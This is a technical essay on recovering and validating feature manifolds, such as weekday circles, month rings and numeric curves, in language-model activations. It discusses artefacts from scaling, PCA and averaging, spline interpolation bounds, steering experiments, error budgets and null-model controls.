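A plot can show a clean arch or loop even when the data contain only an order. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) give an example in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. They measured how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed with each other over 669 votes in 2005 and mapped the results with multidimensional scaling. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

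To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues placed imaginary legislators at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1. With exact distances, multidimensional scaling would recover the line. They instead used 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d for neighbours but compresses long distances, so that the two ends of the line are only 0.63 apart. The map's first two coordinates for a legislator at position x are then approximately proportional to

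sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first coordinate rises along most of the line, while the second rises to the middle and then falls, so plotting them together gives a horseshoe. Position along the horseshoe still gives the correct order, but not which end comes first. The bend comes from the compression of long distances, not from politics.

Cosine similarities between activations often level off in the same way, so a timeline can also form an arch. The arch is a real shape in activation space, and steering along it may work better than steering in a straight line. But it would be a mistake to read the arch as a fact about time, for instance that the model represents 1900 and 1999 as similar.

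PCA can produce smooth curves even from random walks, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component of a walk with T steps is a cosine wave, cos(πkt/T), where t is the step number. It holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Plotting the first two components gives an arch, and plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop.

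Yearly centroids could follow a random walk if each year's typical contexts differed from the previous year's in a random direction. The resulting arch would reappear in a second set of prompts from the same sources, so replication wouldn't expose it. To tell an arch from a real cycle, an analyst can check how far apart the first and last values are in the full subspace. They are neighbours in a cycle, but in a random walk they are on average the farthest apart of all pairs.

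Averaging over overlapping sets of prompts can even create a circle. This could happen in Wurgaft and colleagues' unbalanced months task, where the seven increments give each answer only seven consecutive starting months out of twelve. Suppose each activation retains a vector for its starting month, and these twelve vectors are equally long and perpendicular, with no trace of calendar order. Neighbouring answers share six of their seven starting months, while opposite answers share two. Averaging the starting-month vectors for each answer then gives twelve points whose first two principal components form a circle in calendar order and account for 80% of their variance.

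The circle's radius is about 0.22 times the length of the starting-month vectors, so the circle may be small compared with the model's own representation of the answer. Still, correctly ordered months are weaker evidence in this design than correctly ordered weekdays. Using all twelve increments would remove the effect by giving every answer the same set of starting months.

### Resampling prompts and templates

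Once the design is sound, resampling shows how much the result depends on the particular prompts. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws prompts at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, then repeats the entire analysis on the new set. This includes choosing the principal components and K again, because both choices depend on the sample. After perhaps 1,000 such rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval.

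Prompts built from the same template aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole templates. Suppose a measurement varies between templates with variance 1, and between prompts within a template with variance 1. With ten templates of 20 prompts each, the variance of the mean is 1/10 + 1/200 = 0.105. Treating the 200 prompts as independent gives 2/200 = 0.01, and a confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Adding ten more templates of 20 prompts would halve the variance, but adding prompts to the existing templates could not bring it below 0.1.

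The bootstrap also adds noise, because each resampled centroid scatters around the measured centroid, which already scatters around the true mean. The excess in squared distances therefore nearly doubles, from 2s²/n to 4s²/n. Cross-validated distances avoid this excess only if the analyst splits the templates into halves before resampling within each half. Otherwise, copies of the same template can land in both halves, and the noise they share doesn't cancel.

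Split halves can also estimate a centroid's error without a bootstrap. The two centroids for a value, each computed from n/2 prompts, differ by an average squared distance of 4s²/n, and a quarter of that is the expected squared error of the centroid from all n prompts. Comparing the halves can't detect errors they share, such as interference that varies with the concept, and gives no information about values missing from both.

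Comparing curves from two models is harder, because the analyst has to rotate one onto the other first. The Procrustes distance studied by Pospisil and colleagues is the mismatch left after the best possible rotation. With few inputs and many dimensions, the rotation fits chance patterns, so unrelated networks can look alike. Suppose two networks independently assign each input a random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The true distance is 1.41, but 100 inputs would give an estimate of about 0.11, because any set of 100 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1 can be rotated almost exactly onto any other such set.

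Pospisil and colleagues proved that the worst-case error in the squared distance falls only as 1/√M for M inputs, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Doubling the number of dimensions requires two to four times as many inputs to keep the error the same. Their alternative estimator reduces the bias but increases the variance, lets the analyst set the balance between the two, and gives approximate confidence intervals. Projecting each model's activations onto a few dimensions before the comparison also helps, as long as the projection doesn't cut off part of the manifold.

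## What lies between the sampled points

Most of a recovered curve is interpolation. The weekday spline from Wurgaft and colleagues, for example, has only seven measured points. The spline may pass far from the model's own curve between these points, or the model may have no curve there, only seven separate states that the analyst has joined up. A standard theorem limits how far the spline can be from the model's curve, but it assumes that this curve exists.

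### How close a spline comes

A cubic spline treats each coordinate of the curve separately. Let f(t) be one coordinate of the true curve at feature value t, and let s(t) be the spline through the sampled points. Hall and Meyer (1976), in *Optimal Error Bounds for Cubic Spline Interpolation*, proved that

|s(t) − f(t)| ≤ (5/384) h⁴ max|f⁗|

where h is the widest gap between sampled values and f⁗ is the fourth derivative of f. Halving the gaps makes the bound 16 times smaller. Hall and Meyer also showed that no constant below 5/384 works for every f.

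The theorem requires f to have four continuous derivatives. The spline must also match either the slope of f at both ends or its second derivative at both ends. A loop has no ends, but we can cut it open at one of the days. For seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, the cosine coordinate is symmetric about the cut, and so is its spline, so both have zero slope there. The sine coordinate changes sign under the same reflection, and so does its spline, so both have zero second derivative there. Each coordinate therefore meets one of the two end conditions. The gap h is 2π/7, or about 0.898, and the fourth derivative of a sine or cosine never exceeds 1, so for each coordinate

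|s − f| ≤ (5/384) × 0.898⁴ ≈ 0.0085

Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so the bound is about 1% of that distance. The actual error is smaller, about 0.002 halfway between two days. A straight line between the days would miss the circle by 0.099 at the same point.

Open curves, such as the one for ages, are harder because the analyst doesn't know the true slopes at the ends. The natural spline, a common choice, sets the second derivative to zero there. *How well does a spline fit a function?* (2023) explains Charles Hall's 1973 bound for natural splines, which has an extra term that halves with each interval away from the ends. In *Cubic spline functions revisited*, Jarre (2025) derived a bound that shrinks as h⁴ for a spline that needs only the sampled values. All these bounds assume exact samples, so noise in the centroids adds to the error.

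### Seven points fit many curves

The bound also depends on max|f⁗|, which can't be determined from seven points. A coordinate that completes n cycles per week has a fourth derivative n⁴ times as large as that of a coordinate that completes one. With three cycles, the bound rises from 0.0085 to 0.68.

For a more extreme case, suppose the true curve has a third coordinate, ½ sin 7θ. This coordinate is zero at all seven days, so the curve passes through the same points as the flat circle, but between them it moves as far as half a radius away. The theorem still holds for this curve, but the bound of about 10 is too large to be useful. More prompts about the seven days could never distinguish the two curves.

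The theorem also assumes that f exists between the days. If the model has only seven weekday states, there is no true curve between them, and the figure of 0.0085 doesn't describe anything in the model.

Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. They argue that supporting this assumption requires evidence both that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values should.

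### Steps around the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues looked for this evidence in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They filled 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. They avoided questions about days in the main experiment, because having to answer with the name of a day could make a continuous representation look discrete. The seven day names receive 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position in the question prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues, but only 2% in the new templates at the position where the researchers measured the output.

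Gupta and colleagues built the ring much as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but used layer 2 activations at the day's name. They confirmed that the shortest closed route through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order. They then moved the activation around this ring in equal steps and measured how the output probabilities and the activations in a later layer (layer 28 in Llama) changed at the end of the sentence.

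Equal steps hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days, so the cumulative change looked like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew as the signal passed through the layers, so it doesn't come only from the final conversion into probabilities.

They also measured sensitivity away from the ring. For a given layer-2 activation, they computed the Jacobian of the layer-28 activation, rather than of the output logits as before. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures the overall sensitivity to small changes in all directions. On a grid extending to 1.6 times the ring's radius, Llama's sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

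These minima matter because earlier studies found that natural activations tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. If that holds here, the days are natural states and the stretches between them are not. But the strength of the pattern depends heavily on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

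| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's dimensions | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The plateau argument is about small changes in general, so the last row is the fairest test of it. In that row, the difference is only 12% in Llama and close to zero in GPT-2 XL.

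The weekday tokens could also have produced the pattern, because steering around the ring changes their logits a lot even when they are very unlikely outputs. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all 14 of these tokens (each day's name with and without a leading space), the effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays.

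Even a clear staircase doesn't prove that the representation is discrete, since later layers could be rounding a continuous position to the nearest day. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the model ever uses the positions in between.

### Searching the gaps

The space between two adjacent days might represent time of day, because late Monday is close to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B. They recorded layer-30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected them onto the plane where the unmodified day names form a circle. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, although they noted that they had otherwise found nothing between adjacent days.

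Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama with 22 clock times, but the largest was only 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the model spread each day's 24 hours evenly along that day's part of the ring, midnight would be about 26° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as the clock times did. The model does represent clock time, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane.

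Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. It used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which lead the model to predict an hour. They moved the activation at the day's name up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the ring encoded the time, the predicted hour should have changed by up to 12 hours. Instead, it changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size shifted it by less than 0.03 hours. But a change of that size in the direction separating "late" from "early" phrases, with the direction's component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

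Another possibility is that a point between Monday and Tuesday means "Monday or Tuesday". To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence, and recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke, not around the ring towards the other day. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. In both cases, their average angle from the nearest spoke was about a fifth of a day. Five other phrasings of the uncertainty gave the same pattern, although the spokes of adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

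Averaging the activations would have hidden this pattern. Suppose that half the prompts about Monday and Wednesday produce Monday's activation and the other half produce Wednesday's. If the days are evenly spaced on a ring, the mean lies between the centre and Tuesday, at 0.62 of the radius from the centre, although none of the activations is there. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two groups separately.

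Finally, they searched ordinary text for anything else that might fill the gaps. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799. At first the gaps looked full, because activations for the same day had a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 ring radii and adjacent days are only 0.90 ring radii apart.

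But the preceding text might have shifted all seven days together. To check this, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the mean of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, reducing the variance by about 87%, and seven clusters appeared. If the remaining scatter is equal in all directions, the midpoint between two neighboring days is almost three standard deviations from either. Different contexts had mostly moved or resized the whole ring without rotating it.

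However, every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so the search could find an intermediate state only if context produced it for a named day. Words such as "midweek" might still have activations in the gaps.

### Early and late steering

This evidence seems to conflict with the smooth transitions between days that Wurgaft and colleagues found when they steered in layer 28, at the position where the model gives its answer. Gupta and colleagues found the same smooth transitions there with the same prompts, but when they steered at the day's name in layer 2, the staircase returned.

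They attribute the difference to the number of layers that follow. Near the output, the activation converts almost directly into logits, whereas after layer 2 many layers can amplify some differences and suppress others. The earlier toy model, with seven days on a circle, shows why smoothness near the output is weak evidence. Its probabilities vary smoothly around the whole circle because inner products and the softmax are smooth functions, and they would do so even if the model never produced an activation between two days.

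The two experiments also steer different things, the day in the question and the day in the answer. Steering the day's name in the question gives the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this falls to zero by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never works before layer 18, but works 83% of the time by layer 31. So even if the model represents the day in the question discretely, it doesn't necessarily represent the answer discretely.

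Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one concept, and that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete. They also say further work is needed to explain the plateaus and to establish whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The searches for intermediate activations are stronger evidence for seven states than the sensitivity map is, but discreteness may not extend to concepts such as colour or temperature. For both, Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's outputs changed smoothly when they steered between centroids.

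### A quantity that varies continuously

The mean of a normal distribution can take any value, so an analyst can always create an input whose mean falls between two sampled means. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from normal distributions. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. These activations lie along a smooth, strongly curved path. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families have similar curves.

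Researchers tested interpolation on linear probes instead of on the activations. They trained a classifier to tell the nine means apart, which gave one weight vector for each mean. The classifier's accuracy was 87% at the first layer and 99% at the last. Vectors for nearby means were similar, and a classifier trained to separate two neighbouring means worked less well the further along the curve it was tested. They then combined the vectors for 300 and 400 to predict the vector for 350, and reported that the prediction was close to the trained vector.

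An independent replication confirmed the curved path and the gradual change in the probes. But the similarity between predicted and trained vectors was substantially lower than in the original paper, even with the original code.

The original figures would be limited evidence in any case. All nine weight vectors came from one classifier, so lists with a mean of 350 had already influenced the vectors for 300 and 400. As Sarfati and colleagues point out, the vectors also show only how to read the mean from an activation, not where the activations lie.

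Their steering experiment is closer to a test of the activations. They moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. Along a straight line, the output reached a mean of 500 but was far too spread out. Along a spline through the centroids, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. The replication also confirmed this. But both experiments steered in the last layer, where the weekday results show that a smooth response is easiest to get, so steering in an early layer would be a better test.

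A model can also leave a continuous curve when it moves between two values on it. Sarfati and colleagues gave a model a list of numbers whose mean changed from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations therefore left the curve for a standard deviation of 100 while moving between the two means.

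Interpolation also becomes less reliable when two quantities vary. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean μ and another for the standard deviation σ, crossing at μ = 500 and σ = 100. If c(μ, σ) is the centroid for a given combination, adding the two displacements predicts

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ, 100) + c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)

The predictions didn't match the measured centroids. In the replication, they were accurate near the crossing point but less accurate towards the extreme combinations. Two well-sampled curves are therefore not enough to recover the surface that contains them.

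### Testing an interpolation

The simplest check is to leave out a known value, fit the curve to the others and measure how far it passes from the missing centroid. For the seven days on a circle of radius 1, a spline through six of them passes 0.045 from the seventh, about a twentieth of the distance between neighbouring days. A much larger miss that noise in the centroids can't explain would mean the spline isn't reliable between samples. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because removing a day doubles the widest gap and makes the error bound 16 times larger.

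The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good candidate for this check because Gurnee and colleagues measured the average activation for every count from 1 to 150. They found that ten autoencoder latents, with two or three active at a time, reconstruct all 150 averages well, apart from slight kinks near the latents' own directions. A few well-placed points can therefore describe this curve. However, the autoencoder could train on activations for every count, so this isn't a true held-out test.

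Leaving sampled values out of the fit tests the spline's accuracy at those values, but it doesn't test whether the model has states in the gaps between samples. A spline fitted to seven isolated states arranged in a circle would pass as easily as one fitted to seven samples from a continuous ring.

The check also has to measure position, because successful steering is a much looser criterion. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) fitted splines to the days of the week, with and without some of the days, and steered models towards random points on them. A language model judged the resulting text for relevance, fluency, instruction following and variety of days. Leaving out days lowered the combined score (maximum 2) from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.93 to 1.84 in Gemma 3 27B and from 1.73 to 1.64 in Qwen 3.5 4B. But the score can't show whether the curve passed near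 the missing days, because it would have fallen by only about 0.03 or 0.04 if one day had disappeared from the outputs and the other six had stayed equally common.

To find out whether the model has intermediate states, the analyst needs inputs that belong in the gaps. These are easy to make for a continuous quantity. For example, a list of numbers can have a mean of 325. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tests models that process both images and text with sequences of 11 images that change gradually, for example from yellow to red or from a standing man to a lying one. The models' representations passed through intermediate positions, although training on language could have forced them into separate categories. For weekdays, the analyst first has to guess what might lie between two days, and a negative result rules out only the guesses tested. The analyst also needs to compare any activations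 that appear in the gaps with activations from matched contexts, as in the web excerpts, because context alone can move them there.

The last check is to steer early as well as late, and to choose an output that can express intermediate values. If a model can answer only with the name of a day, its most likely answer must jump somewhere, even if the representation is continuous. A predicted hour or mean can change gradually, so a lack of change halfway between two samples is much more informative.

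## Telling the sources of error apart

In practice, several errors affect a recovered curve at once. Combining the earlier results on bias and noise into one formula shows which errors can mask each other.

### An error budget

The centroid for value z, averaged over n prompts, is

ĉ(z) = φ(z) + η̄ + b(z) + e(z)

Here φ(z) is the point on the manifold, η̄ is the harmless constant shift, b(z) is the bias from other features that vary with z, and e(z) is sampling noise. For two values z and z′, let v = φ(z) − φ(z′) be the true difference and β = b(z) − b(z′) the difference in bias. If s is the scatter of activations for one value, then

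E‖ĉ(z) − ĉ(z′)‖² = ‖v‖² + 2v·β + ‖β‖² + 2s²/n

The four terms are the true squared distance, a cross term, the squared confounding and the sampling noise. An autoencoder's average residual for each value enters the formula in the same way as b(z), so the autoencoder adds no new kind of term.

To compare the result with a concept distance d, the analyst subtracts k²d², where k converts units. The misfit for one pair is then

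(‖v‖² − k²d²) + 2v·β + ‖β‖² + 2s²/n

The bracketed term is the mismatch between the model's geometry and the chosen distance. Analysts usually fit k to the same data, so an error in a few pairs can make the other pairs look wrong too.

In an invented example, a model places the twelve months evenly on a circle of radius 1. An analyst averages ten prompts per month, with s = 2. The prompts come from travel advertisements, which promote summer holidays most in January. A summer-holiday feature's contribution, measured from its yearly mean, follows a cosine wave over the year. It is a vector of length 0.4 in January, zero in April and October, and the opposite vector in July. The feature's direction is at 60 degrees to the direction from January to July and perpendicular to the line from April to October.

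| Pair | True squared distance | Cross term | Squared confounding | Noise | Measured distance, 10 prompts | Measured distance, 1,000 prompts | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 4.00 | −1.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.96 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| April–October | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| March–April | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

With ten prompts per month, the estimated distance from January to July is almost exactly right, because noise lengthens it by about as much as bias shortens it. With 1,000 prompts per month, there is much less noise to offset the bias, and the distance is 13% too short. A cross-validated distance would reveal the bias even with ten prompts per month, since it removes only the noise term.

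The cross term is the only one of the three error terms that can be negative. If the holiday feature's cosine with the direction from January to July were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the cross term and the squared confounding would cancel for every pair of months. The averages would form a perfect circle of radius 1, tilted out of the model's own plane. Every distance between months would be correct, but January's centroid would be 0.4 from its true position, and steering around the circle would also change the holiday feature.

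### What should change

Changing the experiment can separate the error terms, which can't be told apart from a single set of distances. The table lists how each source's contribution to the misfit should respond to each change.

| Source | More prompts, same templates | New templates | Different concept distance | Larger model, same family | More values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Shrinks as 1/n, down to the scatter between templates | Shrinks further | Stays | No clear prediction | Adds more to lengths along the curve |
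| Interference that varies with the concept | Stays | Changes | Stays, but a flexible distance can hide it | No clear prediction | Stays |
| Autoencoder error | Stays | Mostly stays | Stays, but can be hidden | Needs a new autoencoder | Kinks become visible |
| Wrong concept distance | Stays | Stays | Shrinks, including on held-out values | Usually stays | Pattern becomes clearer |
| Limited capacity | Stays | Stays | Stays, but can be hidden | May shrink | Stays |
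| Uneven training text | Stays | Shrinks if context resolves an ambiguity | Stays, but can be hidden | Stays if the text is the same | Local kinks become visible |
| Poor interpolation | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

New templates are most useful when they break the link between concept and context. The matched excerpts that Gupta and colleagues used for weekdays break it most completely, because the preceding text adds the same vector to every day's average, so β contains only what the day itself adds.

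The larger-model column applies only if the two models differ mainly in size. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied ordered quantities such as bracket depth and code indentation in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They scored how much an attention head rearranges the distances between centroids as one minus the correlation between the distances before and after the head's projection. For indentation, the highest score was 0.21 in the smaller Gemma model, 0.33 in the larger one and 0.80 in Qwen, which is between them in size. Someone comparing models from different families could easily mistake a difference in architecture for an effect of capacity.

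Sampling noise is hard to separate from the fast waves that a model with more dimensions can keep, because both make neighbouring months look too far apart relative to opposite ones. With ten prompts per month and no confounding, the flat circle in the budget would give a ratio of opposite to adjacent distances of 2.1, the same as the noiseless six-dimensional loop of months in the earlier worked example. Comparing split halves of the data can tell the two apart, because only real waves recur in both halves.

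A steady drift in the prompts' contexts can look like the model stretching a timeline. New prompt templates can separate these two explanations. However, no new data from the same model can separate a wrong choice of concept distance from uneven spacing in the model, because both describe the same mismatch between the assumed distances and those in the activations.

### The discarded principal components

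The text embeddings of dates and colours are the hardest case. Modell and colleagues found that isometry with a simple distance was plausible only after they projected the embeddings onto the first few principal components. They doubted the usual justification for this projection, that the remaining components are mostly noise, because those components often showed clear structure. Their best explanation was that the model captures a much richer kind of similarity than the distances they compared it with.

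The dates show why the projection is hard to judge. Each date appeared in only one form, such as "1st January", so the date determined the whole text. As an invented example, suppose the embedding contains a yearly circle of radius 1, and each day number from "1st" to "31st" adds its own vector of length 0.5, perpendicular to the circle and to the other day vectors. Then 1 January is 0.71 from 2 January but only 0.53 from 1 February.

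Principal component analysis would keep the circle and drop the day numbers. The circle has a variance of 0.5 in each of two directions, while the day numbers have about 0.008 in each of 30. The dropped directions together hold about a fifth of the total variance. After the projection, distances along the circle match the calendar almost perfectly.

The projection removes the day numbers, which are interference if an analyst wants to recover the position in the year. But an analyst who wants to know how the model relates dates would lose a finding, the closeness of 1 January and 1 February. Analysts can't tell from the size of a component's variance whether it is interference or a finding.

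To check whether structure in the discarded components comes from the spelling of the dates, an analyst could compute one set of embeddings from forms like "1st January" and another from descriptions such as "the day after New Year's Eve", then calculate cross-validated distances in those components. Only structure that belongs to the date itself should remain. The analyst could also add a term for day numbers to the concept distance, fit the term's size on some of the dates, and predict distances between the others in the full embedding. If the expanded concept distance predicts these well, the projection removed part of the model's geometry.

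Choosing the number of components that gives the best correlation would also fit the data to the hypothesis. Reporting the correlation for every number of components would avoid this.

With a language model, the analyst could also swap the discarded components between prompts and see whether its answers change. But a text embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers to test. The closest substitute is to check whether removing the components changes which texts a search returns.

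### Comparison with null data

Meaningless data can also easily produce clear structure in a plot, as a dispute about categories shows. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each possible output token. They predicted that the vector for a category such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that sibling categories form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They tested these predictions on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database of English words.

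In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the code with five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. The same right angles and polytopes appeared, as they did when the researchers replaced the trained vectors with random ones. "Joy" came out roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

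Part of the explanation is a preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, it can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose that a, b and c are three such vectors of length one. If a made-up category contains all three and a subcategory contains only a, then

(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0

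The result is zero whatever the words mean. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but two random directions in its 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 1/√2048, or 0.022. Polytopes are even less informative, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

In the final version of their paper, Park and colleagues include controls that support part of the result. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, parent categories stayed perpendicular to the child–parent differences, which confirms that this test is weak evidence on its own. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The parent categories and differences stayed close to perpendicular with the real vectors, but had cosines of around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

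Meaningless vectors should give about that value. If the token vectors are perpendicular and each category's vector is a simple average, the expected cosine is −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the number of words in the parent category divided by the number in the child. This gives −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. With the real vectors, however, held-out words had a projection close to 1 on their own category's vector, compared with close to zero for shuffled vectors. The held-out test is therefore still evidence for shared category directions, but right angles and polytopes by themselves are not.

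The simplest null model for a feature manifold is a set of random vectors. The seven days of the week can be joined by 360 closed routes, so the shortest route through random vectors would follow calendar order about one time in 360. For the twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. Calendar order is therefore strong evidence against unrelated vectors, but smooth drift in the contexts would also produce it.

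*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics, discusses "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in principal components even when the data contain none. Noise, smooth change over time or small shifts between observations can cause them. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose them, because it destroys the smoothness as well as the calendar order. A better null is a simulated random walk with steps as long as the measured ones.

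An open random walk has one dominant component, unlike an evenly spaced circle. But a random walk through twelve months that returns to its starting point has two equal leading components, each with about 31% of the variance, and together they trace a circle. The contexts in which months appear could follow such a walk, since text about December resembles text about January. Only matched contexts or new templates can rule this out.

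A high share of variance in one component should also be compared with a null, because two tight clusters would put nearly all the variance in one component even if the centroids did not form an ordered curve. Bassi and Tomar found that one component explained more than 90% of the variance between centroids for bracket depth in the middle and later layers. But in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, depth 0 was distinct and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical.

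Null interventions have a similar problem. Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's coordinates in the top three directions with those of a token that had a different label. In every task and model, this reduced a probe's accuracy more than 28 times as much as replacing the coordinates in three random directions. But random directions hold very little of the variation in a space with thousands of dimensions, so replacing the coordinates in them changes little. The size of numbers also passed this test, although its centroids formed no ordered curve. A stricter control would replace the coordinates in three other directions with equally large variance. Bassi and Tomar also note that their test shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

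### Accurate recovery does not show use

A recovered manifold can pass all these checks without being the structure the model computes with. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found an example in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. The model represents months and weekdays in circles, so it could answer by rotating around a circle. They found that it instead adds ordinary numbers, turning August into 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14, and then converting 14 to February.

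The model's errors suggest that it does not add months by rotating around a circle, since rotation would treat four months after November just like four months after January. On questions about months, the model was always correct when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% correct when the answer wrapped around into a new year. Large offsets explain part of this gap. With offsets of at most twelve months, overall accuracy was 82%, which implies that the model still got about a third of the wrap-around questions wrong.

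To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces at the last token whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping eight dimensions changed the starting month as predicted in 93% of tests, and swapping another eight changed the offset in 98%. Just after it, they could no longer swap the starting month cleanly, but they could swap the answer in 85% of tests.

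The circle was in the wrong place for this computation. Probes found it at the token that names the month or day, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, the last token instead contained circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each circle encodes a number's remainder after division by its period. For example, 4 and 14 share a position on the circle of period 10.

Swaps between tasks gave the most direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant subspace from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted sum for over 60% of all the month questions, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. For twenty months after October, which the model answered incorrectly, the swap recovered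 the correct sum, 30. In such cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of the addition. The table shows accuracy when the researchers set these neurons to zero, and when they set all the other neurons in that layer to zero instead:

| Task | Unmodified | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
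|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

This doesn't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by replacing a day's circular coordinates. Their result shows that later layers read the day from those coordinates. But a model could also read seven days from seven points in a scrambled order, so the result doesn't show that the layers use the circular arrangement.

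The finding also means that misfit could come from averaging activations by the wrong variable. In the months task used by Wurgaft and colleagues, the sum is 14 for six of the seven questions whose answer is February, and 2 for the other. In layer 18, a centroid for February would therefore mix the representations of 14 and 2. Sorting the activations by sum would help, but adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't.

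Steering gives weaker evidence for the number circles than swaps do. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and the effect varied considerably between prompts. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work, describes the account as compelling but incomplete. The numbering of weekdays is also unclear, since swaps worked best with Monday as 5 and steering worked best with Saturday as 0.

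A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), trained the model further on the months task. Training on the answers alone sharpened the circles with base-10 periods in layer 18 and left other periods unchanged, so this training strengthened the model's existing addition method. Both studies cover only questions that add an offset. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model turns 14 into February. It may still use the month circle for that step, since the circle reappears at the last token after the addition.
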